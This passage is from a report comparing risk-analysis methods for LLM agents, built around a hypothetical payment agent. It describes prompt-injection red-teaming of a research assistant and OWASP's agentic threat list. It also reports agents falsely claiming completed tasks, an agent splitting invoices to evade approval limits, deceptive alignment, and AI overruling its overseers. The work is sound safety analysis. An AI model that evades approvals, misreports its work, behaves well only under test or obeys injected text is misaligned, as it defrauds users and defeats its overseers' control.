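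The system tested was NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and produces a report. Each of the 22 threat scenarios had an entry point, a goal for the attacker and a way of scoring success from 0 to 1. Some attacks came directly from the user, such as requests for dangerous information. Others came indirectly, through search results, for example to add a phishing link or false financial figures to the report. Human testers wrote an initial attack for each scenario, and software produced variants. There were 21 attacks per scenario, each run five times, for a total of 2,310 runs.

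At least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios. Between the first summary and the final report, the average score for indirect attacks fell from 0.38 to 0.17, while the score for direct attacks barely changed, going from 0.42 to 0.44. This is probably because each rewrite drops material unrelated to the user's request, which removes some planted text but keeps whatever a malicious user asked for. A threat model on paper could have listed both routes, but it could hardly have shown that rewriting would weaken only the indirect attacks.

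According to the paper, the last two stages cut the risk from indirect attacks by 68% and 65%. Cuts that large would have lowered the score from 0.38 to about 0.04. The reported figures fit if 68% and 65% are the shares of risk that remained, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 ≈ 0.17. On that reading, each stage removed about a third of the risk, which is useful but much weaker protection than the paper describes.

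Ghosh and colleagues then told the final stage to leave out links and phrases unrelated to the topic. This instruction roughly halved the scores for the scenarios it was meant to prevent, but each still succeeded at least once. Another language model did much of the scoring. In a sample of 99 reports, it agreed exactly with human judges 76.8% of the time, and its average score was slightly lower than theirs.

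The assistant's tools can only search, so the worst it can do is write a bad or dangerous report. A company can learn little from the results about what a similar attack could do to an agent that makes payments.

### How OWASP made its list, and why catalogues lag

OWASP, the software security non-profit, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), the list took more than a year and drew on over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. A review board included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the project's leaders, says in the presentation *Agentic Security* that the team combined real incidents with expert views and held a large public consultation.

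These are the ten entries, in order:

1. Attackers redirect an agent's goals.
2. An agent uses legitimate tools harmfully.
3. An agent gains or passes on more authority than it should have.
4. Tools or other components from outside are compromised.
5. An agent runs unsafe code.
6. False information enters its memory or context.
7. Attackers forge or alter messages between agents.
8. One fault spreads through several agents.
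9. People trust an agent too much.
10. An agent departs from its intended purpose.

Sotiropoulos illustrates the ninth with a case much like the payment agent. An assistant tells a finance worker that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the company's policy requirements. But a false memory has influenced the check, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment. The STPA analysis found that the clerk's screen might lack information about a changed account. This example adds that the screen might also give false reassurance.

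A catalogue built from experience is always somewhat out of date, because a failure has to happen, someone has to notice and report it, and the contributors have to agree that it deserves an entry. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which announces the list, names a particular incident or demonstrated attack for six of the ten entries. Cascading failures and forged messages between agents are among the four without one. Experts evidently included these partly because they anticipated them, which reduces the lag but also makes the list less of a record of what has happened.

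Microsoft's catalogue needed a substantial update within about a year. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that red teaming over that year confirmed some of the original predictions, disproved others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. The red team added seven categories. Some cover attacks that followed changes in technology, such as images that mislead agents operating a computer screen, and abuse of the plug-in protocols that had become standard. Others cover failures that were possible before those changes, including the redirection of an agent's goal without taking over the agent itself, which OWASP had put first on its list six months before the update.

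Products can also spread faster than anyone can revise a list. OpenClaw, an open-source system for building agents, came out in January 2026. Within 48 hours people had used it to create more than 2,100 agents, and an audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities. Testers also found 336 malicious plug-ins in its marketplace. OWASP's month-old list already covered these under compromised components, so a broad entry can cover a product that came out after it was written. But a company would still have had to examine OpenClaw to learn which plug-ins were malicious.

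The catalogues are far from independent, so agreement between them is weak confirmation. Two members of Microsoft's red team sit on OWASP's review board. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also point out that Microsoft's taxonomy cites an earlier OWASP document, and that NVIDIA's framework relies heavily on OWASP's guide to threat modelling. Using the overlap between these lists to estimate how many threats are still missing would probably give a number that is much too low.

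Microsoft recommends using its taxonomy for threat modelling rather than as a compliance checklist. For each category, a team should ask whether the failure can occur in its own system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. OWASP's documents had the highest coverage score of the 16 frameworks that Nguyen and colleagues compared, but when a catalogue is the starting point for studying a particular agent, its coverage score matters less than how well the team answers these questions.

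### What a test can prove

A successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail. If testers get the payment agent to change a supplier's bank details by emailing it, its instructions don't reliably prevent this. The test only shows what attackers with the testers' level of access could do, so a note planted inside the system proves less than an email sent from outside.

Tests can also measure how people behave, which is hard to do on paper. In Microsoft's year of red teaming, getting past human approval was the failure that testers exploited most consistently. One way was to send so many requests that the person stopped reading them. An analyst can guess from a diagram that the clerk might do this, but only a trial with a real clerk will show whether it takes ten requests or two hundred. Microsoft advises generating the summary on the approval screen from the action the agent is about to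 take rather than from the agent's description of it.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. In three of NVIDIA's 22 scenarios, none of the 105 runs succeeded. Suppose each run were an independent sample of what real attackers would try, with the same probability p of success. The chance of no successes would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁵, which is still 5% when p is about 2.8%. So the result would be compatible with an attack that works once in 36 attempts. An attacker can send a thousand emails cheaply.

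Even that calculation underestimates the risk to the defender. The 105 runs repeated 21 attacks five times each, so they weren't independent, and a real attacker learns from failures. Ghosh and colleagues warn that passing a fixed set of attacks doesn't prove a system is secure. The email assistant, for example, seemed to resist the attack in six cases out of ten, but it resisted in fewer than two in ten once it checked its memory before replying. Testers should therefore find out why an attack failed before they count the failure as evidence of safety.

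### Harm without an attacker

Threat modelling can uncover some honest mistakes because analysts imagine someone causing them on purpose. An analyst who asks how a crooked supplier could get paid twice for one bill will quickly think of the supplier sending a reminder with a new invoice number, and the same control stops both this fraud and an accidental double payment. A supplier might also divide a large bill to stay under the approval limit. A weekly cap on the total paid to each supplier would prevent that, and would also stop the agent from splitting a payment on its own initiative.

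Taking the attacker's side doesn't work when nobody benefits from the failure. For example, no attacker has a reason to make Polish suppliers wait longer than English ones. An analyst looking for attackers also wouldn't easily notice that the agent's notes are gradually changing its behaviour, unless they happened to ask who could exploit the change.

Some evidence suggests that security specialists underrate harm that involves no attacker. OWASP keeps a separate top ten for applications built on language models, and for the 2026 edition it compared practitioners' votes with public records of incidents. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, reports that the OWASP team collected 7,714 incidents and could classify 6,639. The final ranking gave the votes three-quarters of the weight and the incidents a quarter. Practitioners ranked misinformation, meaning false or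 misleading output that seems credible, near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, which was the widest gap on the list. Misinformation can come from an ordinary model error, without any attacker.

Prompt injection showed the opposite pattern. Practitioners ranked it first, but on incident numbers alone it would have fallen outside the top ten. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer reach public databases. This is plausible, but a low count could also mean that successful attacks are rare or go unnoticed, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the incident data.

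The scope of a red-team exercise also affects what it finds. Ghosh and colleagues studied deliberate misuse and left out accidents caused by ambiguous requests or unfamiliar conditions. They add that their measures can't yet detect deception or misaligned goals, which need different behavioural tests.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) had a wider scope. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had memory, email, file storage and the ability to run commands, under benign as well as hostile conditions. The study describes 11 cases and some failed attempts. Several of the problems were familiar security failures, such as obeying people who didn't own the agent and disclosing sensitive information. But in several cases, agents also reported completing a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't.

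A false report like that can do harm without any attacker. If the payment agent tells the clerk it has paid an invoice when it hasn't, the supplier waits and the clerk has no reason to check. The 11 cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Testers could look for them by giving the payment agent a week of ordinary invoices and comparing its messages with the bank statement.

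## Which methods find failures that arise between parts or build up over many steps?

Suppose the payment agent takes 50 steps to process a batch of invoices, and each step goes right 98% of the time. If the steps are independent, all 50 go right in about 36% of batches (0.98⁵⁰), so nearly two batches in three have at least one error.

An analyst who lists the steps one at a time can easily miss how errors compound. Each step works 49 times out of 50, and its failures, such as a misread date, look easy to fix, so it gets a low rating. Nobody rates the batch as a whole, because it isn't on the list. Seven of the IBM developers in the study by Lee and colleagues had noticed this compounding.

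A risk register that Khoo and colleagues filled in for an internet research agent has the same weakness, because it scores risks separately even though they can combine. Unreliable websites and made-up content each get an impact of 4 out of 5. Missing records of the agent's decisions get only 2, partly because the agent takes its steps in sequence, which makes it easier to trace. But the agent might pick up a false claim from a website and build a report on it, and without good records nobody could work out later where the claim came from.

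### Errors that cluster and errors that someone corrects

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the arithmetic around to ask how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to a given level. If each step succeeds with probability p, then t steps succeed with probability pᵗ. The length H at which the chance of success falls to s is therefore:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

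An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 34-step task. At 99%, it has about the same chance of completing a 69-step task, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps it can take with the same chance of success.

The formula assumes that nobody corrects errors. If a checker corrects four-fifths of the payment agent's errors, each step is in effect 99.6% reliable, and the chance of a clean batch rises from 36% to 82%. An analyst who ignores such checks will overestimate the risk of failure.

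It also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that 90% of batches have no errors, but in the other 10% a false note makes every step fail 20% of the time. The average step still fails 2% of the time, but each bad batch now contains about ten errors. The company can't tell from the average error rate whether errors are scattered, in which case it needs a check at every step, or clustered, in which case it needs to find the false note.

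Sinha and colleagues tested whether one mistake makes the next more likely. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when models had to answer without reasoning first, even the accuracy of the best one tested, Qwen3-32B, fell below half within 15 turns. They then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors they planted, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not.

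So whether errors cluster depends on the model, and an analyst can't tell from a diagram whether they will. The tests used 2025 models on an artificial task, though Sinha and colleagues report the same effect in more realistic tests of agents. Removing earlier answers from the conversation also helped. The payment agent can't easily do that, because it keeps notes so that earlier decisions will influence later ones.

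*World Model Science* (2026) also found that agents' errors are correlated over time and form cascades of limited size. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, says that treating errors as compounding independently is a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law. It describes an alternative pattern in which runs tend either to go fine or to go badly off course, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

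### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

In one test in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" instead, sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use this case to explain why labelling a single bad step isn't enough. The harm came from the renaming, the message to the wrong person, the agent's false belief that Alex had received it, and its failure to stop and check.

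They then traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, looking in each for the earliest error that led to the failure and for any evidence in the record that contradicted it. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before an error became visible was 67% of the run's length. Contrary evidence appeared before the failure in 72% of the runs, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

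FMEA can underrate failures that people would notice but not act on, because its detection score covers only whether anyone would notice. The payment agent's nightly reviewer could get a good detection score for flagging a wrong account number, even if nobody reads its flags.

The results also suggest that an analyst has to look for weak steps by individual agents as well as how the effects spread between agents. Of the 95 errors, 71 began in an agent's goals, plans or evidence, while 11 began in the messages, shared memory and division of work between agents. Most failures that spread through a group started as one agent's bad decision.

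Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the restored agent would have followed a faulty plan or rule again.

Wang and colleagues also found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then gave a final answer that no agent had written. The people who first labelled these runs had mostly blamed one of the other agents. Checking each agent separately wouldn't have revealed the cause, which lay in how the software reacted to the filter.

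That last finding comes from a simple text search. The others are less certain because a language model, Claude, classified the runs after reading each one once. The study also includes only failed runs. Agents may ignore contrary evidence just as often in successful runs, so the 88% doesn't show that ignoring evidence causes failure.

### FMEA and STPA on the same image generator

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from failures that had already happened. To see what two methods predict about the same AI product, the best available study is the 2023 one by Rismani and colleagues on an image generator. They applied FMEA and STPA to three parts of the work separately:

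| Part of the work | FMEA: failure modes | STPA: unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals mean very little. For the training data, the lead analyst listed three to five failure modes for each of six filtering steps, so the FMEA total had to fall between 18 and 30. The counts also measure different things, since one unsafe command can have several causes and one broken filter can make several commands unsafe.

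With both methods, the researchers found that filters might let through harmful images or remove so much that too little training data remained. Both methods also led them to a less obvious problem, which they hadn't seen discussed before. A filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the software might not recognise the words that artists from those groups use.

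Only STPA revealed that the ethics team's requirements might reach the product team too late. Every filter could then work as designed and still be the wrong filter. STPA treats a command that comes too late as a standard type of unsafe command, and its diagram included both teams as controllers. The FMEA started from the six filtering steps, which didn't include agreeing on the requirements.

An FMEA could have included that step, and "requirements arrive late" would then have been an obvious failure mode. So the difference came partly from what the analyst chose to include. STPA also contributed, because it requires the analyst to ask who sets the rules for each part, which makes the two teams harder to leave out. The analyses of use differed in the same way. The FMEA covered the filmmaker entering prompts and choosing images, while STPA also covered a client who explains too late what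 the video should contain.

FMEA looked more closely at single steps and found some very specific faults. For example, a filter on users' requests might miss inappropriate Arabic words written in Latin letters, which a developer could quickly test for.

Rismani and colleagues don't report how many entries matched between the two lists, so we can't estimate how many problems both methods missed. The same person led both analyses, using the same interviews and workshops, and could have carried ideas from one to the other. That would make the lists more alike than if separate teams had written them. An image generator also doesn't choose a sequence of actions as an agent does, so the comparison is evidence about failures between parts and between teams, but not about failures that build up over many steps.

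### A coding agent inside a company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* studies a coding agent that a leading AI company uses for multi-step work on its own software. The company is a generic one that the researchers reconstructed from published safety policies, other company documents and laws. They used three methods, including STPA, to examine how its staff could lose the ability to check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time.

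The first was STECA (systems-theoretic early concept analysis), a relative of STPA for systems that exist only as a description. The analyst reads the description and checks whether someone is assigned to give each command, whether that person gets the feedback they need, and whether people with overlapping duties coordinate. Anything missing counts as a finding.

The researchers found about 50 gaps this way, mostly of two kinds. Where the documents described technical controls in detail, the researchers questioned whether those controls were fast or thorough enough. At the management level, whole roles were missing. The documents mentioned pausing a model and reporting incidents without saying who was responsible for either. They described limits on what the agent could access, but not who kept those limits up to date. They also named someone who could expand the agent's use before a full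 audit, but nobody who could reduce it.

The researchers point out that these are gaps in what companies publish. A company may well have someone in charge of pausing a model and not mention it. A company that used STECA on its own plans could find out whether they have the same gaps. The plan for the payment agent, for example, might let managers raise the approval limit when the clerk is overworked, without making anyone responsible for lowering it after a fraud.

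The STPA had three controllers: the safety team, a software engineer and the agent. One unsafe command was the safety team stopping the agent after it had done harm. This had two main causes: the team might recognise the danger but have to go through a slow approval procedure, or the warning might be stuck in a queue. In both cases, the stop command works and people give it correctly, but too late. In other scenarios, each person assumed that someone else was watching, or staff got used to warnings that had always turned out to be harmless.

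A language model drafted about 250 of these scenarios. The researchers checked them and then, with a model's help, reduced them to about 30 general ones. In the table of unsafe commands, the column for commands that end too soon or last too long is blank for all seven commands, including the one that changes the agent's permissions. A temporary permission that nobody withdraws would fit there. The table does list an engineer who fails to remove excess permissions, so the analysis identified part of the danger, but it missed how such permissions can pile up, which the researchers found with their third method.

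### When everyone stays within their normal range

The third method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), is for finding harm that can occur without an unsafe command. The analyst describes each activity by up to six features: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. Two activities are connected if the output of one is a feature of the other. The analyst then asks what would happen if several connected activities varied in ordinary ways at the same time.

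Here is how this could look for the payment agent:

| Activity | Ordinary variation | Effect on other activities |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers send invoices | Some leave out the order number | The agent has less to check |
| The clerk confirms unusual invoices | At month end, the clerk sometimes answers without phoning | The agent receives a weaker confirmation that looks the same |
| The agent writes notes | It records the exception but not the reason | Later invoices get the same exception |
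| Managers adjust the nightly reviewer | They make it less sensitive after many false alarms | Fewer odd payments get a second look |

Any one of these variations would probably do no harm, because the other activities would compensate for it, but together they could lead the company to pay for goods that nobody ordered. The FRAM table differs from the FMEA table mainly in its last column, where the analyst follows each variation into the next activity rather than scoring it.

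At the coding company, the researchers found four patterns of this kind:

- The safeguards loosen together. Staff grant exceptions, drop alarms that never caught anything, and review more code with the same number of people.
- A new model arrives overnight, while the monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- The agent's code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work.
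- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and end up checking whether the code fits the explanation.

The first and third patterns build up over months. The second is sudden, and the fourth can happen in a single careful review.

The first pattern is especially serious because safeguards are supposed to back each other up. Suppose three safeguards each miss one harmful change in ten, independently of one another. About one harmful change in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same pressure to work faster loosens all of them until each misses three in ten, about 27 in 1,000 get through. The system then misses 27 times as many harmful changes, although each safeguard misses only three times as many. Someone who reviewed the safeguards one at a time could reasonably judge the loosening of each one acceptable.

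The researchers also report discarding two patterns. In one, the agent leaked confidential information outside the company as a side effect of its ordinary work, which was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. In the other, the safeguards' own software deteriorated, which was an ordinary software maintenance problem. These rejections matter because a method that can generate plausible stories about almost anything needs some way to reject them.

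There is no evidence yet that the four patterns occur in practice. FRAM analysts are supposed to observe how people really work, but these researchers had only documents about how people are meant to work. They had no records of incidents, review times or exceptions, so they declined to rank their findings. They also had to change FRAM's assumption that technology varies little compared with people, because an agent's output varies a great deal.

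The researchers didn't run FMEA or HAZOP, so the study also isn't evidence that either would have missed these problems. They considered both but set them aside because, in their view, FMEA concentrates on failures of single components and HAZOP requires well-defined process steps with a clear intention.

HAZOP would probably have done better than they suggest. Applying the guide word "late" to the function "stop the agent" immediately gives the delay scenario, and applying "less" to "review each change" would lead the team to discuss overworked reviewers. Safeguards loosening together would be harder to find because a HAZOP team normally considers one deviation at a time, so it would have to notice that several separate entries had the same cause.

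### Groups of agents

When a company uses several agents that work together, there are more connections to examine and some new ways for the agents to fail. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 paper by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia, describes six failure modes for groups of agents within one organisation and suggests how to analyse each.

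| Failure mode | What happens | Suggested analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's mistake spreads through the others' work | Test each agent's essential skills, then plant an error and follow it |
| Communication failure | Agents misread or leave out information | Study their messages, and see what happens when a channel changes or closes |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents that run on similar models have the same blind spots | Give them the same difficult cases and compare their errors |
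| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce each other's mistakes | Compare their judgements alone and in a group |
| Deficient theory of mind | Agents misjudge what the others know or will do | Have each agent predict the others' actions, and check the predictions |
| Mixed motives | Agents with different targets work against each other | Simulate many rounds and compare each agent's results with the organisation's |

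In one example of a cascade, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K on a chart as 105K. As a result, a purchasing agent orders ten times too much material, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a shipping agent books a fleet of trucks. Only the first agent makes a mistake. The company would analyse this by putting the wrong number into a test copy of the system and adding up the resulting costs. The misreading's severity would then reflect its effect on the whole system, which an analyst looking only at the forecasting agent could badly underestimate.

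Monoculture is the most relevant of the six to the payment agent, whose nightly reviewer is also a language model. If both run on the same model, a forged email that gets past one may well get past the other. The company could show both the same 200 emails, half of them forged, and count the forgeries that both miss. If each misses ten, that count could be anywhere from zero to ten.

The six failure modes form a threat catalogue, and other lists now also include failures that arise between parts. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for people who audit AI systems, has entries for emergent behaviour and for failures that cascade through networks of agents. But an auditor can't tell from an entry called "cascading failure" which number, passed between which agents, would cause one. The list by Reid and colleagues is more useful because each entry comes with a way of investigating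 the particular system.

They recommend simulation as the main tool before a system goes into use, because agents' behaviour depends on what has already happened to them. A test that sends each agent a single message can't show how it behaves after 50 messages. Simulating normal conditions may miss rare failures, so they also advise disturbing the system by cutting off a tool, giving agents contradictory goals or adding a faulty agent.

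Their examples are invented, and they acknowledge having little data on real failures. Nobody has measured how many failures their suggested tests would catch. They also leave out agents and software that other organisations control. The payment agent's double payment starts with such software, and a simulation would reveal it only if someone had thought to make the simulated suppliers send reminders under new invoice numbers.

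### What the cases show about each method

A search of preprints posted since 2025 found no study that ran a principle checklist and a hazard analysis on the same LLM agent, though one may exist elsewhere. Older research is unlikely to include one. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, and most of those systems were vehicles, ships or robots.

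There is no direct evidence on whether principle checklists find these failures. The principle of accountability could lead someone to ask who may pause the agent, which is one of the gaps that STECA revealed. But a general principle seems unlikely to help someone discover that three safeguards are loosening for the same reason, unless they already suspected it.

FMEA did about as well as STPA on the image generator within the steps that the analyst had listed. It is weaker at showing how small failures add up. For example, each of the audit agent's many misreadings was rated marginal. An easy improvement is to add and rate a row for the whole run, such as "process 50 invoices without an error".

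The evidence that STPA finds failures between parts is better than the evidence that it finds failures that build up over many steps. It led to the late requirements that FMEA missed, though only in one study with one lead analyst. Its diagram shows who controls what at one moment. An analyst can find a delay in it, but to find a gradual change they have to imagine the same diagram a year later. FRAM suits gradual change better, but so far the evidence for using it on agents consists of four plausible patterns at a fictional company.

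Only records of real runs have shown how errors build up in agents, and those are available only once the system is running. Hazard analysis and the study of runs can support each other. If a FRAM analysis suggests that the payment agent's notes could slowly weaken its checks, the company can put three months of old invoices through a test copy and count how often it phones the supplier. The test copy has to keep its notes from one day to the next. If the testers clear them every morning, perhaps to keep the tests comparable, the agent will phone the supplier every time and the test will miss the problem.

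## Which methods find failures that come from the model's own aims?

In the earlier example of misalignment, the payment agent splits a €3,000 invoice into smaller payments so that it can pay on time without waiting for a slow clerk. Each method gives an analyst a different way to record this:

| Method | Possible entry | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Principle checklist | "Misaligned actions" | The entry doesn't mention invoices or approval |
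| FMEA | The function "get approval for large invoices" fails | Nobody knows how often to expect it |
| STPA | The agent pays part of a large invoice without approval | The analyst has to think of that condition |
| FRAM | A slow clerk and a strict deadline together lead the agent to change how it pays | The method assumes that no one is working against the safeguards |
| Threat modelling | The agent is the attacker | The analyst has to think of suspecting it |

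Lists can name misalignment directly. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives misalignment, deception and power-seeking as possible sources of a loss of human control (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). A company that works through such a list will at least discuss the subject. But the approval limit will come up only if someone asks which of the agent's rules get in the way of its task.

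In FMEA, too, a lot depends on how the function is worded. An agent that splits the invoice has succeeded if the function is "pay every invoice before its due date", but failed if it is "get the clerk's approval for every invoice above €1,000". Even with the second wording, the failure is hard to score, because a new model has no record of past failures from which to estimate occurrence, and the chance of detection depends partly on the agent itself, which logs the payments as separate purchases.

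In STPA, the analyst records the unsafe command first and considers the motive only in the last step, as one possible cause. FRAM is more restrictive because, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* points out, it assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions. The split invoice is a borderline case, since the agent is arguably doing its best to pay on time. An agent that kept adapting to whatever its reviewers looked for would clearly violate the assumption.

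Threat modelling already has a suitable category, the insider. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that acts against people's intentions because of goals it acquired in training. It compares such an agent to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the company's goals, and who seems loyal, does useful work and passes audits. Catalogues sorted by type of attack tend to misclassify this threat because it has no outside attacker. For the payment agent, the analyst can skip how an attacker gets in and ask what someone with the agent's permissions could do.

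The survey also claims that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, but this is true only because the survey defines the threat as an agent that behaves correctly in tests. Other agents with unintended aims do misbehave in tests, some of them very often.

### Does the motive matter?

There is a good argument that analysts can identify hazards without knowing the motive behind them. Leveson's *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* includes both intentional and inadvertent losses, and defines a hazard as a state of the system, regardless of intent.

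The hazard is that a large invoice is about to be paid without approval. The agent may have thought that the limit applied to each payment separately, the supplier may have divided the bill, or the agent may have split it to meet the deadline. If the payment software adds up everything paid towards one order and stops at €1,000 until the clerk approves, it prevents the unapproved payment in all three cases. The company doesn't have to decide whether a language model can have aims.

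The motive matters more when the company chooses a remedy. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, point out that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and goes ahead. A clearer instruction would probably be enough for an agent that misunderstood the limit, but it might do nothing for one that understood it and went ahead.

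### Safeguards that fail together

A model's motive also affects how failures combine, which is a serious objection to ignoring motive. Safeguards protect much less when their failures are correlated, as when the same pressure weakens several at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes an extreme case in which ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time but always fail together, so nine of them add no protection.

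Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques, mostly training methods, against seven conditions in which such techniques might fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure conditions. Their comparison was theoretical and did not cover monitoring or approval limits.

An agent that works against its safeguards could produce this correlation. Suppose the payment agent has three safeguards, each of which misses one bad payment in ten by chance. Suppose also that in a share q of cases the agent acts strategically and gets past all three. The chance that all three fail is then:

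P = q + (1 − q) × 0.1³

Without strategic behaviour, P is 0.1%. If q is 1%, P rises to about 1.1%, 11 times as high. But the failure rate of each safeguard rises only from 10% to 10.9%, so a company that tested its safeguards one at a time could easily overlook the change.

Safeguards can also fail together when no model is acting strategically. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. AI models also tend to make the same errors. In a study of twelve models and 224 programming problems, Nogueira and colleagues combined five programs by majority vote and got less than half the gain in reliability that independent errors would have allowed. Other research cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* found that models' errors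 become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. A company that replaced both the payment agent and its nightly reviewer with better models might therefore get fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them might get past both models.

The objection undermines the claim that three safeguards are enough, but it doesn't remove any hazards from the list. An analyst using STPA could respond by adding to each hazard a scenario in which the agent's own aim is the common cause, then checking which safeguards would still work. A limit in the payment software would still work because it depends on the money actually sent, but the nightly review might fail because the reviewer relies on the agent's logs.

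### Sixteen ways to lose control

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues tried to build misalignment into STPA more systematically. Starting from STAMP, the theory behind STPA, they drew the simplest possible control loop, in which people oversee a system that contains an AI. Then they went through the loop one part at a time and considered how an advanced AI could make that part fail. The main text describes 16 scenarios:

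| Part of the loop | Scenarios | Involving the AI's goals | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people decide what to do | 5 | 0 | They depend on the AI too much to switch it off |
| What people believe about the AI | 6 | 3 | They think it has the goal they intended, but it has another |
| The system that contains the AI | 4 | 4 | The AI ranks its goals differently from its designers |
| Commands and feedback | 1 | 1 | An AI with its own goals doesn't carry out a genuine command |

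The three scenarios about mistaken beliefs correspond to three ideas from AI safety research. In outer misalignment, developers reward something slightly different from what they want, and their tests don't reveal the difference. In inner misalignment, the model acquires a different goal during training. In deceptive alignment, the model behaves well in tests because it recognises them as tests, and pursues its real goal later.

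The first of these is the most useful for the payment agent. Suppose its developers rewarded it for paying on time, but wanted it to pay on time with approval. These two goals lead to different behaviour only when the clerk is slow to answer, so the company should test the agent with a slow clerk.

In one of the 16 scenarios, an AI with good aims understands what the designers wanted better than its overseer does, and it disobeys a dangerous command. This is still a loss of control. If the payment agent refused the clerk's order to pay a forged invoice, the company would be glad that time, but would also learn that the agent can overrule the clerk.

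Barrett and colleagues say that their framework doesn't attempt to address alignment, although half of the scenarios involve the AI's goals. They presumably mean that the framework treats misalignment as a cause of lost control but doesn't explain how to detect or prevent it. They also leave out groups of agents, malicious people, and AI systems that supervise other AI systems, which would include the payment agent's nightly reviewer.

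Barrett and colleagues tried the framework on an invented intelligence agency whose AI agent looks for bomb threats in chat messages, and found that many of the table's general entries applied. This shows that an analyst can use the table, but Barrett and colleagues wrote both the table and the example, and they didn't compare the framework with another method. STPA also contributes less than it seems to. An analyst can see from the diagram that overseers may have a wrong picture of the system, but must already have heard of misalignment to suspect that they are wrong about its goals. The table is probably best used as Barrett and colleagues suggest, as a set of prompts in the last step of an ordinary STPA, much as a HAZOP team uses guide words.

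### Starting from what the system can do

In probabilistic risk assessment, developed for nuclear plants and spacecraft, engineers trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each sequence is. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that the failure rates of separate parts aren't enough for AI, because an AI system can itself discover and exploit ways of failing that nobody knew about. They compare the problem to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

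In their version, the assessor works through a taxonomy of the system's aspects, including its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the actions it can take. For each aspect, the assessor looks for hazards and traces how they could lead to harm in society. The assessor then estimates likelihood and severity within broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and records the assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

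This starting point suits misalignment because the analyst doesn't have to start from a function that fails. The payment agent can plan ahead, knows the approval limit, and can make several payments to one supplier. An analyst who considers those facts together could well think of the split invoice, even if the agent has always behaved perfectly. Khoo and colleagues also go through an agent's capabilities but suggest keeping only documented risks, whereas Wisakanto and colleagues explicitly want to cover risks without precedent.

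Estimating the probability is much harder. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* rejected quantitative modelling of loss of control because there is no agreed way to divide it into steps, no catastrophic case has ever happened, and tests of what models tend to do are too immature to supply the numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues use probability bands because such data are missing, but a wide band may not help anyone decide. Suppose the payment agent handles 500 large invoices a month, and the analyst puts the chance that it splits any one of them between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The agent would then split anywhere from one invoice every 20 months to five a month, and someone would have to watch it work to narrow that range.

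### What models did in tests

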